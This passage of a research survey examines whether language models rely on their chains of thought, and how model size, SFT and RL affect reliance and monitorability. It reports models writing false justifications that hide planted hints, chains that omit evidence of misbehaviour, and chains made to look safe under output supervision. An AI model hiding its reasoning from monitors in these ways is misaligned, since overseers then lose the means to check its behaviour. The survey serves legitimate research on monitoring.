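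In other studies, training changed reliance even though the tasks stayed the same. RL made Fu and colleagues' base model rely far more on its chain for addition, and Yu and colleagues raised reliance on eight tasks by showing a model good reasoning before RL. Training probably didn't make either model worse at these tasks without a chain. It more likely gave them steps worth using, so reliance must depend on how much a model can gain from a chain as well as on its accuracy without one. That gain depends partly on what the model has learned to write.

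Xin had also hoped to study the amount of pretraining, using OLMo 2, but none of the models was good enough at the task for a useful test of reliance. The 1-billion-parameter versions, from 0.3 trillion training tokens to the final release, produced at most 1.4% of chains correctly up to the edit. The 7-billion model was at 3% after 2.9 trillion tokens and reached 20% only in its final release, which had also been through a maths-heavy stage of training.

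### Could the models have learned to do it internally?

If models of this size can't track four swaps internally, a lack of layers probably isn't the reason. The Qwen3 technical report gives the 14-billion-parameter model 40 layers, which is more than the number of swaps in even the longest problem. A network also doesn't need a separate layer for each swap. It could work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2 while it works out that of swaps 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. By pairing swaps in this way, it could handle 24 of them in five rounds.

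Theorists have good reason to think that no fixed number of layers is enough to track five or more objects through a long enough list of swaps. With four objects, however, a suitable network of fixed depth can in principle handle a list of any length. The models' failure at four swaps therefore reflects what they have learned, and further training on direct answers might change it without adding layers.

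Llama 3.2 3B's no-chain score doesn't measure tracking. The model got 0.2% of the problems with at least four swaps right without steps, well below the 4% that guessing would give, probably because most of its answers were not valid arrangements. A low no-chain score can evidently come from trouble with the format, though this doesn't affect the larger models, which scored almost exactly at chance.

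### Relying on steps a model could do without

Problems with two swaps are the best test of the difficulty view, because the larger models can solve many of them internally. Xin expects models to eventually rely less on such short chains as that ability grows.

The published figures suggest that the model's reliance on its written steps hadn't fallen yet. The post-trained 14-billion-parameter model followed all but seven or eight of 1,800 edits (99.6%). Even if all of those failures were on the 300 problems with two swaps, it followed the edit on at least 97% of them. It could solve 58% of the two-swap problems without writing anything, so it still followed a wrong line in the text on most of the problems it could solve unaided.

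This is a problem for the claim that models rely on their chains only when they have to. Models seem to use their steps on problems they can't solve without them, but they may also use them on problems they can. A defender of the claim could reply that 58% is far from mastery and that reliance may fall once a model is nearly always right on its own. The format may also have encouraged the model to rely on the text, since all three worked examples continue from the line above.

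The two-swap problems also help explain why Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains. Qwen3-14B solved essentially all of these problems with its steps, so its answers with and without a chain would match on about 58% of them, and that share would rise with its no-chain accuracy. By Lanham and colleagues' measure, the model would then seem to rely less on its chain, even if it still followed nearly every edit. Most of Lanham and colleagues' tasks were multiple-choice questions that the largest model could often answer directly, while none of Xin's models could do so on problems with four or more swaps.

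*MonitorBench*, a 2026 benchmark that Xin cites, shows a similar split. More capable models tended to write reasoning that was less informative to a monitor, but reasoning was more informative when the factors that decided the answer also shaped the intermediate steps.

### Why the same models recover from errors in maths

Xin's results appear to conflict with those of Aravindan and Kejriwal, whose larger models lost less accuracy when a solution contained a wrong equation. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. With an error planted in a GSM8K solution, Llama still solved 61% of the problems and Gemma solved 39%. In Xin's box task, Llama returned to the correct path 2% of the time and Gemma almost never did. Each model had the same size and training in both tasks, so neither factor can explain the difference between the tasks.

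Xin's explanation is that a maths error usually contradicts information still in the question, so a capable model can recompute the figure. Recovering in the box task, Xin argues, would mean silently working through every earlier swap. But the edited chain above still shows the correct arrangement from step 1, and the line for step 2 names the swap. A model could find the error by redoing that one swap, which should be no harder than checking 3 × 12.

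The format may be a better explanation. In a maths solution, a model can write that a figure looks wrong and work it out again. The box task has a fixed line for each step and no room for comments, and Xin had switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models might have commented. If so, the difference between the tasks depends as much on what the model is allowed to write as on how hard the problem is.

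Another of Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests gives Xin's explanation some support. They changed the units in a step, for example from minutes to seconds, but kept the quantity correct. This change doesn't contradict the question. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with keeping about 19 percentage points more of the original accuracy after a wrong equation, but only 6.5 points more after a change of units. However, some questions didn't specify the units of the answer, and the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models.

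They also removed the later steps of a solution and asked for the answer. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model lost 15 points, its 8-billion model lost 10 and its 675-billion model lost none. Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost none, but it wrote the missing steps out again, so these results don't show that larger models can finish the calculation internally.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning at larger scale

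Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and most of the evidence on larger models comes from companies studying their own. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports thirteen evaluations of how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. Some check whether the monitor can tell that a planted hint changed the answer. Others check whether it can identify the steps the model took on problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores monitors as Xiong and colleagues do, a method that is closer to measuring disclosure than reliance.

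OpenAI pretrained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, then trained them all with RL on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that had reached the same capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computing and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

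These models performed equally well when they could write a chain of thought. The larger ones wrote shorter chains, so they presumably did more of the reasoning internally, as both the size view and the difficulty view predict. Longer chains also give a monitor more to read, whatever the reason for their length. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability in two of its frontier models during RL. It rose early in training and then changed little on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the chains got shorter during training and monitorability fell. Outcome RL may therefore affect the same model differently depending on whether the task requires the chain.

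With a large team at OpenAI, Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, turned to no-chain ability itself. The team found that models reasoned better without a chain when their base model had a lower perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

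where $t_i$ is the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The connection between perplexity and no-chain ability makes sense because ordinary text often gives a result without the working. To predict the "31" in "so 31 of the pens worked", a model has to do the arithmetic before it writes the number. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that lower perplexity goes with higher no-chain ability after fine-tuning, and asked developers to publish both measurements for their models.

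A developer can lower a model's perplexity by adding parameters, using more data or improving the training methods. A model can therefore come to rely less on its chain of thought without growing, which favours the difficulty view over a simple effect of size. This also gives pretraining a role that the debate between imitation and RL tends to leave out.

Pachocki's team reports a different effect for RL, which, along with training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what its chain contains. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that such control was low in early 2026, but Financial Express reports that it is much higher in GPT-6 Astra. The necessity argument gives less assurance about a model with such control, because the model might still write the results it needs in a form that a monitor fails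 to recognise.

The team expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale, but calls both of its measures imperfect proxies. One reason for caution is that a model could often solve the two-swap problems without its chain of thought, but followed the chain anyway.

### When depth is no longer fixed

GPT-6 Astra fits the prediction better. The Stack reported that OpenAI found Astra often wrote shorter reasoning chains that left out evidence of misbehaviour, and that more of its chains were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI linked the change to Astra's ability to do tasks without first writing out its reasoning. The evidence is a correlation across a few models that also differ in other ways.

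Astra's architecture complicates the explanation. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, the model uses recurrent depth, so it can run its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes this as letting the model think for longer before each token of its chain. A model that could do 40 rounds of computation between tokens could do 120 if it ran the same layers three times, so some tasks that once required a written chain might not need one.

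OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not cause the decline in Astra's chains of thought. But OpenAI linked that decline to the ability to reason without a chain, and Pachocki's team found that some architectural changes improve this ability. Both claims can be true if recurrent depth added little to Astra's ability to reason without a chain. Training a version of Astra the same way but without recurrent depth would test this.

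## Why different tests rank the same models differently

Researchers have tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI trained with RL, in three ways. It ranked second of twelve models when Young planted hints in the questions and checked whether its chain of thought disclosed them. It ranked eleventh of twelve when Han and colleagues planted flawed arguments in its reasoning. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted single steps from its solutions to GSM8K problems, 89% of the deletions left the answer unchanged, and they called its reasoning decorative. The first result fits the view that RL makes reasoning genuine, while the other two fit the view that RL does harm. Some of the dispute over training and size may come from the choice of test.

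### Young's survey of twelve models

Young's survey is the broadest evidence that disclosure has little to do with size. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. It answered every question once as written and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer.

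Five of the hints added text: a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, a metadata tag containing the answer, a statement that the automatic grader expected it, and a message presenting it as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options. It changed only 186 answers, and Young excluded it from the disclosure rates, which cover the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the wrong answer under one of the other five hints.

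Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second scoring method searched for keywords and passed the remaining chains to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Parameters in billions (active, if fewer) | Listed training | Disclosure, Claude | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 (37) | RL | 89.9% | 97.6% |
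| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 (5.1) | RL | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | RL and SFT | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 (11) | RL | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 (37) | RL | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 (10) | RL | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | RL | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 (3) | RL and SFT | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | RL and SFT | 60.9% | 67.4% |
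| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | RL and SFT | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | RL | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | RL | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Young fitted a straight line to Claude's disclosure rates against the logarithm of active parameters, the ones a model uses on each token. The R² was 0.07, and Young concluded that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does.

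Young didn't include training method in any regression. RL is the only training listed for eight of the twelve models, and those eight include the ones with the highest and lowest disclosure rates. All twelve had some RL, so the survey can't compare RL with imitation alone. Model families also differ in data and architecture, and either could explain the gaps between them.

The result on size depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. In Young's own figures, total parameters predict disclosure with an R² of about 0.55 across the eleven models of known size, or about 0.49 with the second scoring method. Accuracy on the questions without hints also predicts disclosure fairly well across all twelve models, with an R² of about 0.47. These correlations undercut the claim that size hardly matters, though they don't show that size causes disclosure, because the large and small models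 differ in many other ways. Eleven models are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of active parameters, since an R² below about 0.36 would not be statistically significant.

Pairs of similarly sized models are better evidence for Young's view. OLMo-3.1-32B disclosed hints 25 percentage points more often than QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 15 points more often than DeepSeek-R1. Something other than size must explain those gaps. However, they shrink to 5 and 3 points with the second scoring method.

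Young also cites the two OLMo models as evidence for training over size, which is odd because they come from the same developer and differ greatly in size. By Claude's judgement, the 32-billion model disclosed hints 24 points more often than the 7-billion one. By the other method, it disclosed them 8 points less often. (The larger model is also a later release, so its training probably differs too.)

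### How the judge changes the ranking

Young writes that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two scoring methods, but Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, finds that they change, using the same 10,276 cases. Overall disclosure was 69.7% as judged by Claude, 74.4% by keywords alone and 82.6% by keywords and panel together. Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place with the panel to seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

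The two methods agreed least on the professor hint, with a kappa of 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword-and-panel method accepted 883 chains that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the other method rejected. Most of the 883 mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the model's own work.

The companion paper calls both readings defensible. Claude's seems closer to the truth in these cases, because in every one the model had given a different answer without the hint. A chain in which the model claims to have reached the professor's answer independently is therefore probably misleading, even though it mentions the professor. A looser rule could still suit a monitor that only has to flag chains for a person to check.

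Claude was the more lenient judge on metadata hints, accepting 297 chains that the other method rejected, including some with only a vague phrase such as "the expected format". Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so we don't know which method is more accurate. The panel also received only 4,000 characters of each chain, or roughly 1,000 tokens. That would cover a median-length chain from GPT-OSS-120B (951 tokens), but only about a quarter of one from OLMo-3-7B (3,818 tokens).

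The type of hint can affect disclosure more than the choice of model. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the professor's influence 24% of the time and the grader's 96% of the time, a wider gap than between the best and worst models in the survey. Across all twelve models, disclosure ranged from 36% for the supposed earlier conversation to 79% for the stolen answer key. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking openly. The mix of hints that changed answers also differed between models, so a model's overall rate partly reflects which hints worked on it.

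Results for DeepSeek-R1 differ even more between studies. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it disclosed hints 39% of the time, compared with 75% or 95% in Young's survey, depending on the scoring. Young's hints were more explicit. The grader hint, for instance, was in plain English, while Anthropic's was Python code. Young also notes that the hosted version of R1 may have changed between the studies. Even the smaller gap, 36 points for nominally the same model, is larger than most of the differences between models that people have tried to explain by training or size.

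### One model across three tests

Few models appear in more than one of these studies. The table gives the results for those that do, and lists DeepSeek-R1 separately from the models that DeepSeek distilled from it.

| Model | Hints disclosed (Young) | RFEval score (Han and colleagues) | Necessary steps on GSM8K (Basu and Chakraborty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% (2nd of 12) | 27.5% (11th of 12) | 10.9% (8th of 13) |
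| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% (6th) | Not tested | 28.4% (6th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% (5th) | Not tested | Not tested |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Not tested | 64.2% (3rd) | 91.3% (2nd) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Not tested | 56.5% (7th) | 92.5% (1st) |

Nobody has shown that any one model both discloses most hints and needs nearly all its steps. Readers could easily conclude this about R1 because Basu and Chakraborty call their two distilled models "DeepSeek-R1".

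The tests of GPT-OSS-120B examined different text. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its answer in another. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in 93% of the model's reasoning and 0% of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the answers may have been too short to mention it. Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-OSS-120B replied to 62% of medical questions with a single letter.

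Basu and Chakraborty concluded that those replies contained no reasoning steps. But GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning before answering Young's questions, so they most likely examined only the text after the reasoning, as they probably did with o4-mini. If so, the 10.9% is weak evidence about whether the model's answers depended on its original reasoning. The figure also varied greatly with the task, from 0.3% on film reviews to 43% on chained arithmetic problems they wrote themselves.

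Han and colleagues inserted their flawed arguments into the model's reasoning channel. GPT-OSS-120B usually failed at the point where its own reasoning took over, because it changed position without saying what was wrong with the argument. On maths, where it scored only 16%, its output averaged 643 tokens after a flawed argument and 689 without one. No other model in the study stayed so close to its usual length on maths. This suggests that GPT-OSS-120B often solved the problem again from the start, which fails the test if the model doesn't comment on the flawed argument.

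A penalty on repeated words may also have affected the *RFEval* ranking. Han and colleagues applied it to every model outside the Qwen family, and it could discourage a model from quoting the argument it rejects. Qwen3-32B ranked first without the penalty, but Qwen3-8B, which also ran without it, scored below average.

GPT-OSS-120B's three results are compatible, because a capable model could mention most hints that sway it, solve a problem again when its reasoning contains a bad argument, and answer a school maths problem correctly after someone removes a sentence from its explanation.

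The two distilled models did fairly well on *RFEval* and very well on step deletion. Models score better on both tests when their answers change in response to edits in the preceding text. Disclosure doesn't depend on this sensitivity, so there was little reason to expect a disclosure test to rank the models the same way.

### Influential and decorative steps in one chain

A single score for a chain also hides differences between its steps. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each sentence separately. They alter the numbers in a sentence by up to 3, cut the chain just after it, and ask the model to answer immediately. Then they measure how much this changes the probability of the model's original answer.

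They do this twice, with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The average is the True Thinking Score (TTS):

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big),$$

where each Δ is the change in probability under one of the two conditions.

The second condition helps with redundant steps. In the pens problem, if "3 × 12 = 36" comes before "36 − 5 = 31", the model can easily work out 31 without the second step, so altering that step might lower the probability of 31 only from 0.99 to 0.95. If the earlier step instead reads "3 × 12 = 38", the probability might be 0.80 with the second step intact and 0.20 with it altered. The score averages the two drops, (0.04 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.32, although a test that only deleted the step would probably classify it as unnecessary.

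Even with this correction, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B on competition maths problems scored 0.005 or less, which Zhao and colleagues treat as decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative steps, though not in strict order of size.

This result is the opposite of what the scale view predicts for a fixed set of problems, but it isn't strong evidence against that view because the models came from different developers. A model that repeats and checks its work more often will also have a larger share of decorative steps, even if it relies just as much on its other steps.

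Influential and decorative steps alternated within the same chain. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Later steps tended to matter more. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were apparent self-corrections. In one chain, the model wrote that it would compute 10√2 − 10 "more accurately" and repeated the calculation, with almost no effect on its answer. Two tests that edit different sentences could therefore give opposite results for the same chain.

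Two further experiments suggest that the scores reflect a real difference between steps. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains, its accuracy stayed largely the same, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also calculated the average difference between a model's activations on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and tested it on chains in which the model had written a correct check but answered wrongly without using it. Adding the difference to the activations for the check led to the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. Whether a model uses a written step therefore seems to depend on an internal state that researchers can change.

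The scores probably overstate how much of a chain is decorative. The model has to answer immediately after each step, so the scores don't measure any influence the step would have had through later steps. A sentence such as "First, find out how many pens there were altogether" could shape everything the model writes next without changing its immediate answer.

### When the edit changes the reasoning

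All these tests assume that a model treats an edited chain much as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT* using GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B. They had the model add pairs of three-digit numbers, which it might be able to do with or without written steps. They wrote 256 chains in one standard format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", and changed one number at a time.

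On average, the model's next output followed the change 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the line above, it gave the original sum about half the time. So the model had another way to get the answer, presumably from the question or earlier parts of the chain.

Kang and colleagues then let the model continue writing after the change, and sorted 60 of the results by hand:

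| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the error | 13.3% |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to its answer | 3.3% |

In one example of the third and strangest kind of response, the altered chain added 500 to 252 when it should have added 100. The model offset the mistake by subtracting 325, writing "252 + 500 − 325", and reached the correct answer of 427.

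The edit itself may have made the model look as if it hardly relied on its steps in these results. Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, while it solved other problems with no errors in them. They then forced it to use those patterns on the edited chains. For the second addition in the chain, the share of outputs that followed the edit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from other edited chains, the share was only 14.7%, so forcing the model to use recorded patterns didn't by itself cause the increase.

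The most likely explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B normally uses the written number but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong, so the step matters in ordinary use but has much less influence when a tester changes it. Napa and colleagues found that reasoning models, when asked, are only modestly accurate at detecting edits to their chains of thought, but a model could adjust to an error without being able to report it.

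Only a few other steps showed a similar effect, which was mostly weaker, and three-digit addition is a narrow task. Forcing attention patterns onto a model is also an artificial edit, so 73.3% isn't a clean measure of normal reliance. The finding still matters for comparing models, because a model that is better at spotting errors will follow fewer of them, even if it relies on its own correct steps just as much as a weaker model does. If RL or greater size improves error detection, tests that insert errors will tend to show lower reliance in RL-trained or larger models.

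### Disagreements about the word and about the world

One way to sort the disputes is to ask whether the two sides would expect different results from the same test on the same model. Young could agree with Han and colleagues on every fact about GPT-OSS-120B. The model disclosed most of the hints that changed its answer, and it often abandoned a flawed argument without explaining why. These results seem to contradict each other because both are called "faithfulness".

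Whether correcting an error counts as genuine reasoning also depends on the definition. Kang and colleagues provisionally class an open correction as a sign of reasoning, but a model that openly corrects an error and returns to its first answer fails under the formula in *RFEval*. Part of the argument over RL is also about definitions. If RL teaches a model to resist misleading text, its score will fall on a test that rewards following the text and rise on one that rewards resistance. People can agree about that effect and still disagree about whether to call the reasoning more genuine.

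Other disagreements are factual and would remain if everyone dropped the word. One is whether DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is close to 39% for a given set of hints and a given judge. Rerunning both studies' hints on one version of the model would settle it. Another is whether otherwise similar models rely less on their reasoning steps for the same task as they grow. Lanham and colleagues found less reliance in larger models and Xin found more, but they used different tasks and measures. A third is how outcome RL affects a model's use of its own steps, which fell on many of Yu and colleagues' tasks but rose in Fu and colleagues' base model.

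Whether a model uses its unedited steps is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer because researchers usually test this by editing the steps.

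## What each training objective rewards, and whether genuine reasoning can be trained directly

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss or raise a reward. An objective can therefore create or remove a model's reliance on its written steps only if using those steps changes that loss or reward. The formulas for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) show when it does.

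### What imitation rewards

In SFT, the model sees a question *x* and a target text *y*, which consists of someone else's chain followed by the answer. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the *t*-th of the *T* tokens in the target, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token with its current parameters θ. The loss is small when the model finds every token of the target likely. With *c* for the chain and *a* for the answer, the same loss splits in two:

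$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \; - \; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c).$$

Whether the model relies on the chain depends on how it lowers the second term, which is the loss on the answer given the question and the chain. In the pens problem, this term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to 31, whether it subtracts 5 from the written 36 or works out 3 × 12 − 5 from the question. If all the chains in the data are correct, both methods can reach the same minimum loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

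### Small transformers trained on faulty steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested which route models learn. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on two million short calculations, each with one written step. A typical example is "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96", where the answer is 96 instead of −1 because the arithmetic wraps around after 96.

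The researchers then corrupted a chosen share of the questions by replacing a number, and a chosen share of the written steps by replacing the result (the 18 above). They always kept the original answer, so a corrupted step pointed to the wrong result. After training, they put a random number into the model's own step and checked whether its answer changed.

With clean or slightly corrupted data, the answer nearly always changed, so the models had learned to use the step even though the loss didn't require it. Once corruption passed a threshold, the models increasingly ignored the step and computed the answer from the question.

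The researchers attribute this to training favoring the simpler rule when two rules work about equally well. Getting the answer from the step takes one operation, while getting it from the question takes two. To test this explanation, they lengthened the questions so that skipping the step took three operations. It then took more corrupted steps before the models began to skip, which fits the difficulty view because using the step now saved more operations. However, the researchers also changed the point at which the arithmetic wraps around, which may have contributed to the result.

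The model's reliance on the written step also changed during a single training run. With 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, the model first used the step, then guessed almost at random whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally ignored the step. When questions were corrupted more often than steps, it kept using the step. The researchers infer that prolonged SFT may make reasoning less faithful.

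These are tiny models doing one-step arithmetic. The results were much the same when the researchers varied the model's size, but that says little about models with billions of parameters. (A further experiment on shortcuts is hard to use, because the paper treats a lower rate of unchanged answers as a sign of skipping, and by its own definition a lower rate means the opposite.)

Still, the experiments count against the view that the objective alone determines whether reasoning is genuine. With the same loss and the same model, reliance on the reasoning steps varied with the quality of the data and the length of training. Something similar could happen in distillation. A developer who keeps every chain that ends in a correct answer will also keep some with a wrong step in the middle, and training on these teaches the student model to sometimes ignore the steps.

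### What outcome RL rewards

Outcome RL has no target text. The model writes its own chain and answer, and training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x)\big].$$

*J* is the expected reward, and *R* is the reward for one attempt, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The baseline *b* is typically the average reward over several attempts at the same question. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the attempt's chain and answer more likely, and 𝔼 averages over the model's attempts. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

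The log probability again splits into a part for the chain and a part for the answer given the chain. Suppose a model attempts the pens problem four times and gets it right three times, so *b* is 0.75:

| Attempts | Written step | Answer | *R* − *b* | Effect on the chain | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 31 | +0.25 | 36 becomes more likely | 31 becomes more likely after 36 |
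| 1 | 3 × 12 = 46 | 41 | −0.75 | 46 becomes less likely | 41 becomes less likely after 46 |
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 46 | 31 | +0.25 | 46 becomes more likely | 31 becomes more likely after 46 |

Overall, the model becomes more likely to write 36, as supporters of RL say. But both attempts containing 46 train it not to follow that number to 41. Outcome RL therefore discourages the model from relying on wrong steps, including by rewarding it for silently ignoring them. How much this matters should depend on how often the model's own chains contain errors like those in the corrupted-step experiments. This training may also explain why RL made models harder to mislead in several of the earlier tests.

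The strength of the incentive to use a chain depends on what the chain adds. Suppose a model uses its chain on a share *u* of its attempts, with accuracy *q* when it does and *p* when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

$$J = uq + (1-u)p = p + u(q-p).$$

If the chain lifts accuracy from 20% to 90%, using it adds 0.70 to expected reward, but if it lifts accuracy from 95% to 97%, using it adds only 0.02. Outcome RL should therefore strongly reinforce reliance on the chain for hard problems and barely reinforce it for easy ones. OpenAI similarly describes the process as, in effect, a search for the chains most useful for getting a high-reward answer. The prediction also fits Yu and colleagues' finding that reliance rose reliably only on tasks where RL improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

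A reward difference of 0.02 barely favors using the steps, but it would not train a model that already uses them to stop. A penalty on length can. If a developer deducts 0.05 for the tokens in the chain, using the chain lowers the reward by 0.03 on the easy problem but still raises it by 0.65 on the hard one. Training would then remove the chain only where the model does about as well without it.

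### What the simple argument leaves out

The model can only learn from attempts that it makes. If a single parameter *s* controls *u* through the S-shaped function σ from Xin's curve, the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = u(1-u)(q-p).$$

On the hard problem, this is 0.175 for a model that uses its chain half the time, but only about 0.007 for one that uses it 1% of the time. So RL may barely strengthen a behavior that the model almost never shows, even if it would be very useful. This could explain why Yu and colleagues' model didn't come to rely on its chain after RL alone, but did when they showed it a few examples of good reasoning before RL.

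The signal also disappears when every attempt fails, because *R* − *b* is then always zero. Xiong and colleagues found that training on very hard problems did almost nothing to make chains more informative to a monitor, compared with training on problems of medium difficulty. The best problems for teaching a model to use its chain are probably ones it can sometimes solve with a chain and rarely without one.

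The ratio of 35 to 1 also depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides *R* − *b* by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group (*FaithRL*; Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026). If half of the attempts use the chain, the standard deviation is about 0.50 on the hard problem and 0.20 on the easy one. The advantage of using the chain is then roughly 1.4 on the hard problem and 0.1 on the easy one, so the ratio falls to about 14. GRPO therefore gives easy problems more relative weight than the raw rewards suggest.

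*p* and *q* also change during training, which reinforces anything that makes correct answers more likely, including getting better at solving the problem internally. If *p* rises from 20% to 70% while *q* stays at 90%, the reward for using the chain drops from 0.70 to 0.20. The gap *q* − *p* doesn't show why the chain helps, either. Some recent models do better with meaningless filler, so part of the gain may come from having more tokens to compute with, whatever they contain.

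A reward for the output can also change the chain in ways unrelated to correctness. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines training in which a monitor sees and scores only the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise to writing safe-looking chains. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, a safe-looking chain may also make a safe output more likely, in which case training reinforces the chain too.

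The gradient doesn't favour disclosing shortcuts either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints. Following the hints raised the reward whether or not the models mentioned them.

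### Rewarding chains that let someone predict the model

Several teams have tried to train the missing properties directly. In an early attempt, Tanneru, Ley and colleagues tried fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt and edits to a model's activations (*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). Fine-tuning and worked examples brought slight improvements that didn't carry over across benchmarks, and editing activations achieved even less.

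*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reports much larger gains, at least on planted hints. The method rewards a chain of thought if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question.

Suppose a model answers 31 to the pens problem, but 29 when the question includes the professor's opinion. The simulator is given the question with the opinion, the model's chain and the answer 29, and has to predict the model's answer without the opinion. If the chain reads "3 × 12 = 34, then 34 − 5 = 29", the simulator will probably predict 29 and be wrong. If the model writes in the chain that it is deferring to the professor, the simulator can predict 31. A model can't do well by always attributing its answer to the hint, because this would mislead the simulator whenever the hint had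 no effect.

When a chain fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, with up to ten tries. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely:

$$L = -R \log \pi_\theta(c^+, a^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c^-, a^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big).$$

The plus signs mark the chain and answer from a successful example, and the minus signs mark those from a failed one. *R* gives more weight to chains that made a difference to the simulator, λ is 0.4, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term is a weighted SFT loss, so much of this method is imitation of corrected chains. Rewriting was five times as efficient as RL alone.

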